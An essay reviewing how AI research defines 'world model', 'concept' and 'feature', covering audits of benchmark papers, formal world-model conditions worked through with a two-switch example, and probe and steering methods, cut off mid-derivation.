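Polls can show that people disagree about a word, but for "world model" the literature itself shows how far the meanings have spread. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey that covers robotics, video generation and several other fields, describe at least five uses:

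- In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model is often a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, together with a second function that predicts the reward.
- In the computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposal for autonomous machines, it is a component that fills in missing information about the present and predicts what would follow from imagined actions.
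- In broader AI research, it is a general-purpose simulator that supports planning, causal inference and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- In work on video, it is a system that generates future scenes of the physical world.
- In work on what models know, it is an implicit representation of the external world, including knowledge that a language model has picked up from text.

OpenAI's video generator Sora counts as a world model under the fourth use of the term. It doesn't count under the first, the reinforcement-learning definition, because it turns a description into a video without predicting how an agent's actions will change the state or what reward they will bring. Researchers disagree about whether it meets the third, since a video can look right even if the system hasn't represented the causes of what happens in it. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind,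 meets the first because it learned to predict only what it needed for planning, but it doesn't meet the fourth because it doesn't generate scenes that anyone could watch.

Two researchers could therefore agree about everything Sora does and still disagree about whether it has a world model. Evidence for a world model in one sense of the term may also be irrelevant to another sense. For example, a convincing video is good evidence that a system can generate scenes, but testing a claim about an implicit representation requires examining the system's internal activations.

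Zidan and colleagues say that this diversity has fragmented the field, with groups working in relative isolation. That is plausible, but people who build robots and people who generate videos also have different data and goals, so they might ignore one another's papers even if they shared a definition.

### Three audits of published papers

Audits give a better idea of how often definitions are missing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined benchmarks for language models, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined papers about the internal workings of networks. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined papers that used language models to measure social concepts, for instance by having a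 model label posts as offensive.

| Audit | Sample | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 445 articles that introduced benchmarks | 29 experts; two reviewers for a random 46 articles |
| Lin and Liu, first audit | 10 papers, chosen deliberately | One coder, using the main text |
| Lin and Liu, extension | 30 papers | Two coders, using abstracts and basic details such as title and venue |
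| Desai and colleagues | 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks | Two coders on separate halves; one then reviewed the other's work |

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and human reviewers selected the final 445. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 52.2% of those definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, so roughly 182 articles gave a widely agreed definition, 166 gave a contested one, and 97 gave none.

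The judgements behind these figures were only moderately reliable. For the articles that two people reviewed, the average kappa across all questions was .524. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, .524 would mean the reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. Because the figure is an average, they may have agreed more or less often about definitions.

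A benchmark always includes a test, even if the word in its title is never defined, but it may not include an argument that the test measures what the word refers to. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented evidence on this point, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

Lin and Liu asked whether papers that make causal claims state the assumptions their claims depend on. For example, a researcher may patch one part of a network, see the output change, and conclude that the network normally produces its output through that part. This conclusion assumes that patching didn't activate a normally dormant route. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section listing such assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four didn't state them. Five papers treated a good score, such as a large effect from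 an ablation, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three others did so with caveats. The two that distinguished the score from the claim were both critiques of such methods.

The extension to 30 papers adds less than its size suggests. Lin and Liu again report that no paper had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, where such a section couldn't appear. The number of papers that offered a score in place of assumptions was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders. Agreement was low on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers are unclear. The coding rules may be an equal cause, because the coders disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partial disclosure, which the audit's operational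 definition should have settled.

Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social-science journals between 2022 and September 2025. They kept 27, which used models to measure concepts in 50 tasks. In 13 of these papers, covering 29 tasks, researchers referred to the concept with only a word or short phrase. One prompt asked a model to answer 1 if a post was offensive and 0 if it wasn't, without explaining "offensive". Only four tasks came with detailed rules about what to include and exclude. For eight tasks, the papers reported no check on whether the model's measurements were valid.

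This audit appears to judge definitions mainly from the prompts, so some authors may have defined their concepts elsewhere. Desai and colleagues also cite a study in which adding detailed definitions to the prompt sometimes made a model's labels worse. They recommend writing a precise definition mainly so that researchers can check the labels against it. Human annotators can discuss doubtful cases and reach a shared understanding, but when a model labels 68,000 posts, researchers may not notice that its labels don't match what they mean by "offensive".

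### From missing definitions to wrong conclusions

These audits support only the claim that many papers in each of the literatures they sampled leave an important term or assumption unstated. Bean and colleagues have by far the strongest evidence, because they searched systematically and their sample is large. The first interpretability audit can't show how common the omission is, because its ten papers were hand-picked.

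None of the audits shows that a missing definition caused a wrong conclusion. Authors who define their terms may also be more careful in other ways, so a higher error rate among papers without definitions wouldn't show that the omission caused the errors. A paper can also define its terms and still mislead its readers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a generally valid test of grade-school maths, and its authors described both the skill and the task. But presenting the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general misleads readers.

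*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. Benchmarks that claimed to measure similar safety concepts often ranked the models very differently. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings from benchmarks for different abilities often matched about as well as rankings from benchmarks for the same ability, which suggests that the tests don't detect the distinctions that the names imply.

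BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, and it can be scored by accuracy. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so readers may mistake a gain in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

This is good evidence that the choice of test can change the answer to a question such as "which model is safest?" It is weaker evidence about definitions, because the researchers themselves decided which benchmarks shared a concept. They acknowledge that two benchmarks may disagree because each measures a different but legitimate version of it. They also didn't compare benchmarks that have clear definitions with those that lack them. Someone could do this for the benchmarks that also appear in the audit of 445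 articles, using the reviewers' judgements to check whether benchmarks with agreed definitions produce more similar rankings.

### Whether ambiguous terms persist because they are useful

One explanation for why researchers keep using vague terms, despite the trouble they cause, is that vagueness benefits the people who write the papers. "Language models can reason" will attract more readers than "language models can solve grade-school maths problems", even if both describe the same experiment. A vague term also lets an author defend a failed claim by choosing a different meaning. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, note that researchers say a model "hallucinates" when its output is nonsensical, contains factual errors, or includes things absent from the input or from the training data. An author whose claim fails for factual errors could reply that "hallucination"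 meant departing from the input. Olteanu and colleagues don't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, but they warn that unclear terms make it easier to reinterpret results afterwards.

If reviewers and readers reward papers that use bigger words, those words will spread even when every author uses them in good faith.

But a vague claim can hurt its authors too, since critics can attack it under any of its meanings. Vagueness can also serve an honest purpose. Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because they wanted to know what people thought without imposing a view, and geneticists benefited from sharing the loosely defined word "gene". Authors may also leave terms undefined because good definitions are hard to write and many of these concepts have no agreed definition to borrow. Still, 78.2% of benchmark articles do offer a definition, which suggests that most authors aren't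 avoiding the task.

The audits recorded what authors wrote but not what they gained by it, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. Comparing titles with methods sections would help. If authors benefit from ambiguity, those who define a term narrowly in the methods should often drop the restriction in the title, and papers that do so should attract more citations than similar papers that keep it. If the main obstacle is that definitions are hard to write, many authors should start using a good definition once they are given one.

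## A formal definition of "world model", worked through

In July 2025 Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg proposed a definition of "world model" that experiments could test. It covers only a network's internal representation of the current state of whatever produced the network's input. They left behaviour out because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table, and they saw no use in saying that such a program models the game. The definition consists of equations between functions, so anyone who applies it to a real network has to decide which functions to allow and how closely the equations must hold. These decisions can change whether the network counts as having a world model.

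### A world, a network and a readout

Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room. A camera, represented by the function α, turns the state of the room into an image in the input space X. The network f turns the image into motor commands in the output space Y. If the experimenter splits the network in two, f₁ turns the image into activations in a space Z, and f₂ turns the activations into commands.

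The world model M is a simplified version of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. One function, φ₁, goes from the real room to the position on the plan. Another, g, reads a position from the activations. The network contains the world model if both give the same answer:

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

The experimenter doesn't need a mathematical description of the living room if they know where the robot was when the camera took each picture.

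If any function were allowed, every network would satisfy the definition, as with the lookup table for tense, because one could define φ₁ as whatever g returns. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The class for g is usually the linear functions, which makes g a linear probe. For φ₁, they suggest functions a person can describe or compute, such as judging whether a review is favourable, but they admit this class is vague.

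In a much smaller world, we can check everything by hand. Suppose the world is two switches, a and b, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a network receives both values. The network computes c = ab, which is 1 only when both switches are on, and its hidden state is (a, b, c). Let M be 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | c | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
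| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The linear readout g(a, b, c) = a + b − 2c gives M in every row, so the hidden state contains this world model.

### "Learned": whether the input already contained the model

A network may contain M only because its input, X, already contained it. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" if no function from the corresponding simple class can recover it directly from X.

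For the switches, suppose some linear function pa + qb + r gave M. With both switches off it must give 0, so r = 0. With one switch on it must give 1, so p = 1 and q = 1. But then it gives 2 with both switches on, when M is 0. No linear function of the input gives M, so M is learned, and the network's contribution was c.

M would still count as "learned" if a programmer had written c = ab by hand, because the definition doesn't require that training produced the model. Whether M counts as learned also depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose the network received the same information as four numbers, one for each combination of switches, with a 1 for the actual combination and 0 for the rest. M would then be the sum of two of those numbers, which is a linear function of the input, so it would no longer count as learned.

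Inputs that unfold over time can be misleading in the same way. If a network sees only a series of positions of a swinging pendulum, finding the pendulum's speed in its activations with a probe doesn't show that the network has computed something hidden. Subtracting each position from the next gives roughly the speed, and subtraction is linear. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens that applies to many such systems. If n numbers describe the full system, then 2n + 1 successive values of a single measurement are usually enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of it.

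### Maps of the world in word statistics

The condition matters most for a well-known claim about geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. On places not used to train the probe, the one for the largest model reached an R² of 0.911, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A probe on the same model for the year in which historical figures died reached 0.835. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude in their abstract that the models learn "literal world models".

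Li and colleagues reply that showing such a model is learned would take more work, because word co-occurrence statistics, which record how often words appear near each other, already contain a rough linear map. Names of French towns appear near "French" and the names of other French towns, so towns that are close on the map have similar statistics. Li and colleagues point out that this structure remains when researchers compress the counts to a few dimensions, which matters because raw counts have so many dimensions that some linear function will fit almost anything.

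Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. Suppose that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

where the distance is in miles for places or in years for dates, and C is some function. Simple word-vector models learn the main patterns in a table built from these frequencies. When the entries depend only on distance, the patterns are waves, some slow and some fast, that run across the map or along the timeline. A linear probe can add the waves together to approximate a coordinate, and it gets more accurate as it uses more of them. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors and in large language models. When they removed every sentence that mentioned two months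 together, the months still formed a circle, because many other words also vary with the season.

Co-occurrence alone can therefore produce a readable map. The map still reflects where places are, since the statistics have this form only because people write about neighbouring places together.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how far co-occurrence goes on Gurnee and Tegmark's own data. One baseline averaged the static vectors of the words in each name. Another used a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so that places with the same name had different vectors. Neither involves a network that processes the name in context. These are the results for the places and people that have an article vector:

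| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia, a smaller language model, on coordinates. Their R² values match, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also have the right place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, where the place names came from, which gives them an advantage.

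A high R² can also hide a lack of detail. Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a model might represent only which country a place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. Barenholtz found that guessing the average position of the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated at only 0.35 with the true ones, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Gurnee and Tegmark had tried to rule out the country explanation by excluding whole countries from the probe's training. The largest model's error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong place, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a real map. When Barenholtz excluded whole continents,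 every representation did worse than guessing the average.

Whether Llama-2's map is "learned" depends on what counts as X. The model receives tokens and never sees the Wikipedia vectors. If X is the model's own input vectors, averaged over the name, latitude can be read from them with an R² of 0.53, compared with 0.88 from deeper layers. The later layers then add a great deal, and there is a good case that the map is learned. But they may do so by retrieving richer associations, such as which of several towns the name refers to and what people write about it. Meeting the "learned" condition shows that the network did some work on its input, but it doesn't answer Gurnee and Tegmark's question of whether the result is something other than word statistics.

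### Control tasks and what a probe can memorise

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task to find out how much a probe could have memorised. In the real task, the probe labelled each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same throughout, so "run" might have label 7 wherever it appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

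A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the more complicated one could have reached its score largely by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead came from probes recognising individual words.

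The two-switch network does badly on this test. A linear function of a, b and c with an added constant has four adjustable numbers, and there are only four inputs, so it can fit any labels. Control accuracy is therefore 100% and selectivity is zero, even though M is "learned".

For cases where Z has many more dimensions than X, Li and colleagues suggest a related check, which is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a simple readout still finds M. They credit the idea to Hewitt and Liang, but it is closer to the older practice of probing untrained networks, which Hewitt and Liang meant their random labels to complement. The switch example fails this check too, because a linear readout can still recover M when each of the four inputs gets three random numbers as its hidden state. This problem mostly affects tiny worlds. Twenty switches have over a million combinations, and a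 linear probe on a few hundred activations couldn't fit random labels for all of them.

Control tasks have their own doubtful assumption, that a probe's score on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption. If it held, the probe should learn the random labels equally well from any activations.

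A control also has to match the explanation it is meant to rule out. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), shuffled the target values at random and compared errors on the real and shuffled tasks. That guards against memorising, but word vectors would also pass the test, because they predict the coordinates of new places far better than chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to rule out a different explanation. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier positions, so a probe could score well by using position alone. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position removes that possibility, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control.

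### "Emergent" and "causal": what the output has to do with the model

Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function can compute it from the network's output Y. If a network's task is to report whether a review is favourable, its activations must contain that information by the time it produces its output. That information is not emergent, because the output gives it directly. "Emergent" here does not mean that an ability appears suddenly during training.

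A model can be learned and emergent without the network ever using it. Half of the activations might contain M while f₂ reads only the other half. In the strongest case, which Li and colleagues call "causally complete", the output depends on the activations only through M. They don't expect to find that in a system like ChatGPT. The weaker "causal" condition concerns one aspect of the output, picked out by a function h:

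h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

This means some function φ₂ of the world model predicts that aspect. The aspect must also vary, since otherwise a constant would satisfy the equation.

The example is a network that researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. When the researchers held the neuron at 0, the network generated negative text, and when they held it at 1, it generated positive text. Here h is a human judge's verdict on the text. The neuron affects the tone of the text but doesn't determine the next character.

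The two-switch network shows how these conditions come apart. Its hidden state stays the same, (a, b, c), and only the output changes.

| Output | Causal equation on the four inputs | Causal equation when c alone changes | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| a + b | Holds | Fails | Yes |
| a + b − 2c | Holds | Holds | No |

Suppose the network outputs c. M is 0 both when the switches are off and when they are on, but the output is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Any aspect of the output that depends only on M would have to be the same in both cases, so it would never vary, and M is therefore unused. Steering along the probe's direction, by adding (1/6, 1/6, −1/3) to the hidden state, still raises the readout by 1 and lowers the output by 1/3. The output changes because steering altered c, which the output copies. Someone who checked only whether the output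 changed would wrongly conclude that the network uses M.

Now suppose the network outputs a + b, and let the aspect be whether the output equals 1. This matches M on all four inputs, so the causal equation holds on any data collected without intervening. But the output ignores c. With both switches on, changing c from 1 to ½ moves the readout from 0 to 1, which means "exactly one switch is on", while the output stays at 2. The equation therefore fails, and only an intervention could reveal this. Setting c to ½ is a cleaner test than setting it to 0, which gives a readout of 2. That is neither yes nor no, and a defender could choose φ₂ to count it as "no".

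If the output is a + b − 2c, the network uses M, and any change to c affects the readout and the output equally. But the output is M itself, so M isn't emergent.

None of these outputs passes every condition, because when M is a yes-or-no property and a linear function of the output depends on M, rescaling that function gives M itself. M is then readable from the output and can't be emergent. A yes-or-no model can pass both conditions only if the aspect of the output is something that a simple function can't compute. For example, if we add a third switch d and make the output M + 2d, the output ranges from 0 to 3 and is odd exactly when M is 1. No linear function tells odd numbers from even ones, so M now passes both conditions. The sentiment example also relies on an aspect that a simple function can't compute, since it takes a human reader to judge the tone of the text.

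Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds. They looked for neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction, found some that tracked location or date, and took this as strong evidence that the model uses these features. They also ran some ablations and interventions on such neurons, but presented a larger causal world model as a conjecture. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted their results but objected to the word "model", arguing that correlations are not causal, semantic models. His standard may be stricter than that of Li and colleagues, since a network could use a city's coordinates to answer questions, and so pass their causal condition, without representing what causes what in the world.

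### "Local": a model that works only for some inputs

A general language model might track the state of a small world only when the text is about that world. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if the equations hold for a subset W′ of world states. They think this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

Restricting the world to fewer cases makes the causal equation easier to satisfy, but it also makes it easier to find a simple function that computes M from the input or the output, so the conditions that M be learned and emergent become harder to meet. For example, if we ignore the case in which both switches are off, the network that outputs c satisfies c = 1 − M in the remaining three cases. The causal equation then holds on the data, and M appears to be used. But in those cases M also equals 2 − a − b, a linear function of the input, so it is no longer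 learned, and it equals 1 − c, a simple function of the output, so it is no longer emergent. A researcher who chooses W′ after seeing the results and then checks only the causal equation can make an unused model look used. Testing every condition on the same W′ prevents this.

Li and colleagues recommend testing the causal equation on activations that real inputs never produce, such as the one created by changing c, but they don't specify which ones. A real network might use M on every ordinary input and still respond erratically to strange activations, so a failure far from the data is weaker evidence that it doesn't use M than a failure close to the data. Li and colleagues also note that several layers of a transformer may read and write the same information, and an effective intervention may have to alter more than one of them.

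### Simple functions, good approximations and actions

The verdict depends on which functions count as simple. If products are allowed, a + b − 2ab gives M directly from the two switches, so M does not count as learned. For geography, the choice makes little difference to the readout, since Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes raised R² on world places only from 0.911 to 0.926. Li and colleagues also set no explicit limit on h, the function that picks out an aspect of the output. If h had to be linear, the network that outputs a + b would have failed the causal equation without any intervention. With no limit on h, a researcher could search for an aspect that happens to match.

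Real networks rarely satisfy equations exactly, so Li and colleagues accept good approximations and leave the standard to context. They think a readout well above chance can reasonably count as evidence of a world model that explains part of a network's behaviour. But a loose standard for reading M from activations also makes it easier to read M from the input. In the two-switch world, the rule "say yes if either switch is on" is linear and gets three of the four cases right, where guessing gets two. If beating chance is enough, M is readable from the input and so isn't learned, but if the standard is 90% accuracy, it is learned. Measured by R², M isn't linearly readable from the input at all, because the best linear prediction from the switches is always ½, which gives an R² of 0.

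The result also depends on the cut-off for Barenholtz's figures. If an R² of 0.4 counts as readable, both the averaged word vectors and the article vectors contain the world's latitudes, but at 0.7 only the article vectors do. Reporting the difference in R² between input and activations avoids this cut-off, although someone must still decide how large a difference is interesting.

Li and colleagues deliberately left out actions, so their world model represents a state but need not predict what would happen if something changed. Many researchers consider that prediction essential. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a world model to change over time in a way that predicts later states, and to reflect the consequences of an agent's actions, so a static map of cities would not qualify. *WorldFoundry* (2026) calls its definition operational. It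 requires a system to infer the state of its environment, predict how that state will develop, and adjust the prediction when an action changes. "Operational" here refers to these operations, which the system performs. The definition describes them in terms of probabilities but sets no comparison or pass mark, so an experimenter would still have to design the test.

A definition that includes actions can still admit trivial cases. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model by its states, its actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a distribution of starting states. It then treats the text so far as the state, the choice of the next token as the action, and adding that token as the rule. Every standard language model satisfies this definition, including one with random weights. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) objects that many tasks fit such formulas without serving the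 purpose of a world model. A definition that covered actions would therefore need its own versions of the conditions "learned" and "emergent". Li and colleagues name a joint model of states and actions as an important extension, but they haven't written those conditions for it.

### World models as recovered variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, define the term by what a network recovers. Hidden variables z generate the data through a function, x = ψ(z), and each x comes from exactly one z. A representation Φ learns the world model "up to" a set of transformations if some T in that set gives

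Φ(x) = T(z) for every z that can occur

If the set contains only reorderings and sign changes, the representation must recover every hidden variable, though their order may differ and "on" and "off" may be swapped.

This definition is stricter than the one by Li and colleagues, whose M can be any small aspect of the world. It also assumes that the input completely determines the hidden variables, whereas a vacuum cleaner's camera may not show what is behind the sofa. It is less strict in that it has no "learned" condition, so a network that copies its input counts as having learned the world model if the input already lists the hidden variables.

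The main difficulty for Zhang and colleagues is that data alone may not reveal which variables are the true ones. Suppose two independent coin tosses set switches a and b. Then a and M also behave like two independent coin tosses. The data would be the same whether a and b were set directly, or a and M were set and b was then adjusted to fit. Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the researcher chooses M, and a network can contain several world models at once.

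Zhang and colleagues resolve it by assuming that networks prefer simple solutions and that they learn many tasks. If each switch is written as 1 or −1, the product ab is −1 when exactly one switch is on. The degree of a function is the largest number of variables it multiplies together, so a has degree 1 and ab has degree 2. The complexity of a solution is the sum of the degrees of its steps. For a single task whose answer is ab, computing the answer directly has complexity 2. Building the representation (a, ab) first has complexity 1 + 2 = 3, and reading the answer from it adds 1, for a total of 4. For n tasks whose answers are different multiples of ab, the total is 2n when each answer is computed directly and 3 + n when the representation is used, so using the representation is simpler from the fourth task on. Zhang and colleagues prove that a representation can lower the total complexity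 when there are many tasks, but never when there is only one.

They also show that if tasks are a uniform sample of all possible functions, no representation makes them simpler on average than another. If tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the representation that makes the tasks simplest on average recovers the true variables, up to order and sign. In the switch example, many tasks about whether the switches match would favour a network that represents M.

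The theorem describes an ideal learner that always finds the simplest solution, whereas real networks only tend towards such solutions. It also requires some tasks whose answer is a hidden variable. Zhang and colleagues point out that such tasks become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows, and they conjecture that in many settings the theorem doesn't need them. But these tasks matter under Li and colleagues' definition, because a variable that appears in the output isn't emergent. The theorem as proved therefore covers world models that Li and colleagues would exclude as consequences of the task.

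Zhang and colleagues prove that the stricter definition has a consequence for behaviour. For certain tasks, if training covers only states with few switches off, a solution built on the recovered variables makes no errors on the remaining states, while the simplest direct solutions make some. Li and colleagues have no comparable result linking their conditions to performance on new inputs. An experiment could connect the two definitions by training networks on many tasks, none of which outputs a hidden variable, and then testing whether those variables are readable from the activations and whether the networks that contain them do better on unfamiliar states.

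## Formal definitions of "concept" and "feature"

Li and colleagues' definition of a world model also covers single concepts, since M can be as small as one yes-or-no property of a text. But researchers who say that a network "has the concept" of French often mean something simpler, such as that a probe can identify French text from the activations, that changing some component makes the model write in French, or that a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary entry that activates on French text. A network can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

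In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the difference in terms of estimands, the quantities that methods try to estimate. They warn that papers use the word "feature" for different estimands, which makes results hard to compare.

Some definitions combine two tests. Freiesleben says that part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt this definition for dictionary entries. They point out that the usual labels for entries rely only on the first test, because a second language model writes each label after reading texts on which the entry activates. When they steered Llama 3.1 with such entries, the results depended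 heavily on the layer, steering strength and context.

### Components and the properties they stand for

"Feature" can refer to a component inside the network or to a property of the input. Williams and colleagues recommend using philosophers' terms, "vehicle" for the component and "content" for the property it represents. Two researchers could agree that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge and still disagree about whether the vehicle is a neuron or a direction.

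Researchers use "feature" for at least five kinds of component:

| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A single unit of the network | A unit that activates on vertical edges in images |
| Direction | A change to all the activations in fixed proportions | The average difference between French and English text |
| Subspace | Several directions taken together | The circle formed by the months, which needs two dimensions |
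| Dictionary entry | One entry of a sparse autoencoder | An entry labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" |
| Circuit node | A component considered with its connections | A dictionary entry that feeds into another at a later layer |

The choice of definition affects how many features a layer has. Each layer of the small language model Pythia-160M outputs 768 numbers. The layer has 768 features if each number counts as a feature, infinitely many if every direction does, and 16,384 if the features are the entries of a dictionary of that size. Joshi and colleagues use the broadest definition, under which any subspace is a feature, and treat whether a feature means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

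A component can also pass an intervention test without playing any part in the network's normal processing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes such a case, found by Makelov and colleagues. In a simplified version, a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but later layers would react if it changed. The activations are therefore (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it. If a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1) from a run with the concept into a run without it, the activations become (½, ½). Later layers react to the change in the second number, so the output changes through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

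### A probe and a mean difference that point in different directions

Even when a layer carries a concept, different tests can yield different directions for it. Suppose again that the activations consist of two numbers, which now average (0, 0) when concept C is absent and (1, 0) when it is present, so the mean difference δ is (1, 0). Within each class, the numbers follow a normal distribution, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so when one is unusually high, the other usually is too. Assume that the classes are equally common.

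The second number has the same average with and without C, so it reveals nothing about C by itself. But it does reveal something about the noise in the first number. When the second number is 1 above its average, the first is likely to be 0.8 too high for reasons unrelated to C. A classifier can correct for this by subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first. The standard formula for the best linear classifier gives the same answer. With Σ for the table of variances and covariances within a class, the classifier's weights are

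w = Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.36) · (1, −0.8)

This direction is about 39 degrees from the mean difference. It classifies 80% of examples correctly, compared with 69% for the mean difference.

| Test | Direction | Accuracy as a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference between the classes | (1, 0) | 69% |
| Best linear probe | (1, −0.8) | 80% |
| Best single direction for reconstructing the activations, without labels | (1, 0.86) | 61% |

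A researcher using the first test would call (1, 0) "the concept", and one using the second would choose (1, −0.8). The third is a dictionary with one entry that can be positive or negative, the simplest possible relative of a sparse autoencoder. Its direction is about 41 degrees from the mean difference, on the opposite side from (1, −0.8), because it follows the direction in which the data vary most.

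The best direction for steering depends on the later layers. If the output depends only on the first number, steering works best along (1, 0), and a step of the same length along the probe's direction has 78% of the effect. If the output depends on the first number minus 0.8 times the second, the probe's direction works best. In that case, lowering the second number alone would also make the model act as if C were present, even though that number has the same average in both classes.

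Deleting the two directions also has different effects. Deleting (1, 0) leaves only the second number, so no probe can do better than guessing. After (1, −0.8) is deleted, a new probe still gets 59% right. A researcher who deletes the first probe's direction and finds that the model still handles C could wrongly conclude that the model never used this layer's information about C.

Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction between detecting a signal and describing it in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply the distinction to sparse autoencoders, which have two vectors for each entry. The encoder vector detects when the entry should be active, and the decoder vector is what the entry contributes to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder vector as the feature, because the encoder vector may also reflect things other than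 the concept.

### When reading and steering coincide

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out when results from different tests can be about the same thing. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, and they found three versions of it:

- Subspace: the differences between pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
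- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

Their analysis covers the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ, and it has an output vector γ(y) for every word y. The probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

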